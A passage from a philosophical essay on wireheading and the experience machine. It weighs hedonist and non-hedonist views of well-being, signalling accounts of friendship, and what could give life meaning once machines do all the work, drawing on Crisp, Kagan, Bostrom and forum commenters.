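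Crisp's best example is R, who does everything P does but takes no pleasure in any of it. It is hard to believe that R's life is good for her. This shows at most that accomplishments are worthless to a person without enjoyment, and it leaves open whether enjoyment alone is enough. *Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan 2009) explores a view that fits both R and the deceived businessman, on which a person is well off when she takes pleasure in good things that she really has. A wirehead would not be well off on this view, because she has pleasure without the good things.

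### Can something you never notice harm you?

The deceived businessman never found out, so a hedonist can say the deception didn't harm him. Silverstein quotes D. W. Haslett, who demands a reason why something that can't affect our experiences should make us worse off.

The blog post *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) replies that "affects" has two meanings. An event may affect you by changing something in you, or by being something you have reason to care about for your own sake. Suppose your friends read your diary aloud to each other every week and hide this from you perfectly. They change nothing in you, but it doesn't follow that you have no reason to want them to stop. To draw that conclusion, the hedonist must assume that only changes in experience can be bad for a person, which is the point in dispute.

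In any case, the principle hardly applies to a person deciding whether to wirehead. Unlike the businessman, Ruth knows that she would be giving up her brother, even if she would stop minding afterwards.

### Is a wire worse than a machine?

People often treat wireheading and the experience machine as versions of one thing, but they lack different goods.

| Life | Needs false beliefs | Real friends | Apparent friends | Difficult activity |
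|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deceived businessman | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nozick's machine | Yes | No | Yes | Only if it sets real problems |
| A shared virtual world | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wire | No | No | No | No |

Of the two devices, only the wire involves no deception. One commenter on muflax's post wrote that "the semblance of pleasure is pleasure", but that the same is not true of power.

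But the wire also gives its user much less than the machine, which at least provides jokes, arguments and the sight of other people's faces. On Kraut's view, these experiences could be worth having for reasons besides pleasure, so someone who agrees with him might accept the machine and refuse the wire. On the view Kagan explores, neither device's user is enjoying a real good. A strict hedonist would compare the two devices only by how good they felt.

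Even some hedonists might hesitate to choose wireheading. Crisp imagines a soul in heaven choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which has only a mild, drowsy pleasure but lasts as long as the soul likes. If only the total amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's. Crisp avoids this conclusion by saying that the qualities of an experience affect how much we enjoy it. A woman who has enjoyed the wit of *Pride and Prejudice* may find that no quantity of cold lemonade could make up for losing it. Such a hedonist could hold that no amount of plain bliss would make up for losing the enjoyment of friends.

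Crisp then has the angel change the soul's desires so that it wants oyster pleasures far more strongly than anything Haydn had. He concludes that a hedonist must accept that the oyster's life would then be better. denisbider's AI could do the same to anyone who preferred novels. So Crisp's hedonism gives people a reason to refuse wireheading as they are now, but no reason to regret it if somebody changes their desires first.

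### Love and ambition as ways to win allies

A cynic can say that people value friendship and achievement because displays of loyalty and skill attract allies. Crisp suggests something similar about accomplishment. He supposes that hunter-gatherers who achieved more got a bigger share of the goods, along with esteem and status, and this casts doubt on whether accomplishment is valuable in itself.

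Bradford's definition makes the suspicion stronger. In Spence's model of the job market, education works as a signal because it is harder for less productive applicants. Difficulty also separates Hillary's climb from the helicopter trip, and it lets spectators learn something about the climber. Perhaps people admire difficult things only because they are harder to fake than easy ones.

This account plausibly explains why people cheer at marathons, but it fits less well with someone who spends a winter learning to carve spoons and puts them in a drawer. The cynic can reply, as with anonymous gifts, that people keep in private the tastes they formed in public. But then the carver does have the taste, so she would lose something she wanted if wireheading replaced her carving.

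Friendship is harder to fake for long. Suppose visiting an old friend with dementia means giving up an afternoon worth 5 units to the visitor, and earns admiration worth 10 units if other people hear about it. Theo, who values the visit only for his reputation, goes if the chance that they will hear is above one half. Hannah also values comforting her friend at 6 units, so she goes even if nobody will know. People who want allies they can count on therefore have reason to look for friends like Hannah, and one reliable way to seem like a caring friend is to care.

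On this account, friendship usually works as a signal only where the care is real. But Theo can keep his friends for years without caring about them if they stay healthy and gossip a lot, as long as there are enough people like Hannah that they mistake him for one.

Wherever Hannah's love came from, she acts on it for her friend's sake, when nobody else is watching. Its origin doesn't make it a disguised search for status. She might still want to visit even if her friend had the best possible nurses and no longer needed her.

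### When nothing needs doing

Some common objections to wireheading are about duties. A wirehead consumes what others produce and leaves his children for somebody else to raise. If machines produced more than enough for everybody, his idleness would burden other people very little, and these objections would lose most of their force, as denisbider expected.

TheOtherDave and lavalamp, the two commenters on denisbider's post who had examined their own resistance to wireheading, then discussed such a world. lavalamp had objected that a wirehead's friends would miss him and that he would drain resources. TheOtherDave, who was more willing to accept a wire, imagined automated tools that could do any job at least as well as a person while using fewer resources. TheOtherDave would also be inclined to be glad for a friend who moved somewhere out of reach but was certainly happy there.

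lavalamp answered that one of them thought of a wirehead as dead and the other as someone who had moved to Antarctica. For lavalamp, it mattered that nobody could visit a wirehead even in principle, and that he would never make another friend. lavalamp added that, even if wireheading turned out to be best for everyone else, it should at least be like Minecraft, a game about building things, and not like being drugged. None of this is about duty. After setting aside the claims of other people, lavalamp still wanted company and something to do.

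Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines a world in which technology has solved all practical problems. Machines would do all the jobs, and much of what people do in their spare time would also lose its point. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brain. Besides pleasure, which is all that wireheading supplies, Bostrom's candidates for what could still fill a life are rich experiences, activities that people do for their own sake, goals that they set themselves, and ties to other people and to traditions.

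Goals that people set themselves survive automation because the method is part of the goal. A golfer who wants to get the ball into the hole with a club gains nothing from a robot that carries it there. By Bradford's definition, her round could still be an achievement, and so could climbing Everest in a world with helicopters. Some people may find such goals hollow once nothing depends on them. A surgeon who loved saving lives won't get the same satisfaction from practising on dummies after machines have taken over her work, and an AI can't restore what she has lost without putting patients at risk.

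Friendship doesn't need any such invented difficulty. An AI could restore Ruth's boat overnight, and if she only wanted a boat that floats, she would then have no reason to work on it. But if her brother wants to restore it with her, a machine can't take her place, however good it is at carpentry. TheOtherDave's condition was that everything worth doing would get done just as well without him. That is easy to imagine for farming or surgery, but not for being Ruth's brother, because nobody else can do that in his place.

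This reason depends on someone wanting her company. If her brother has taken a wire, or the AI has altered him so that he no longer misses her, she no longer has it, though she may regard that as a further loss. Some people have hardly any such ties. Another commenter on denisbider's post said this was true of them and saw no reason not to wirehead. But if the offer came tomorrow, they thought they might first ask for a few months to see whether they could find the motivation to attempt anything in the real world.
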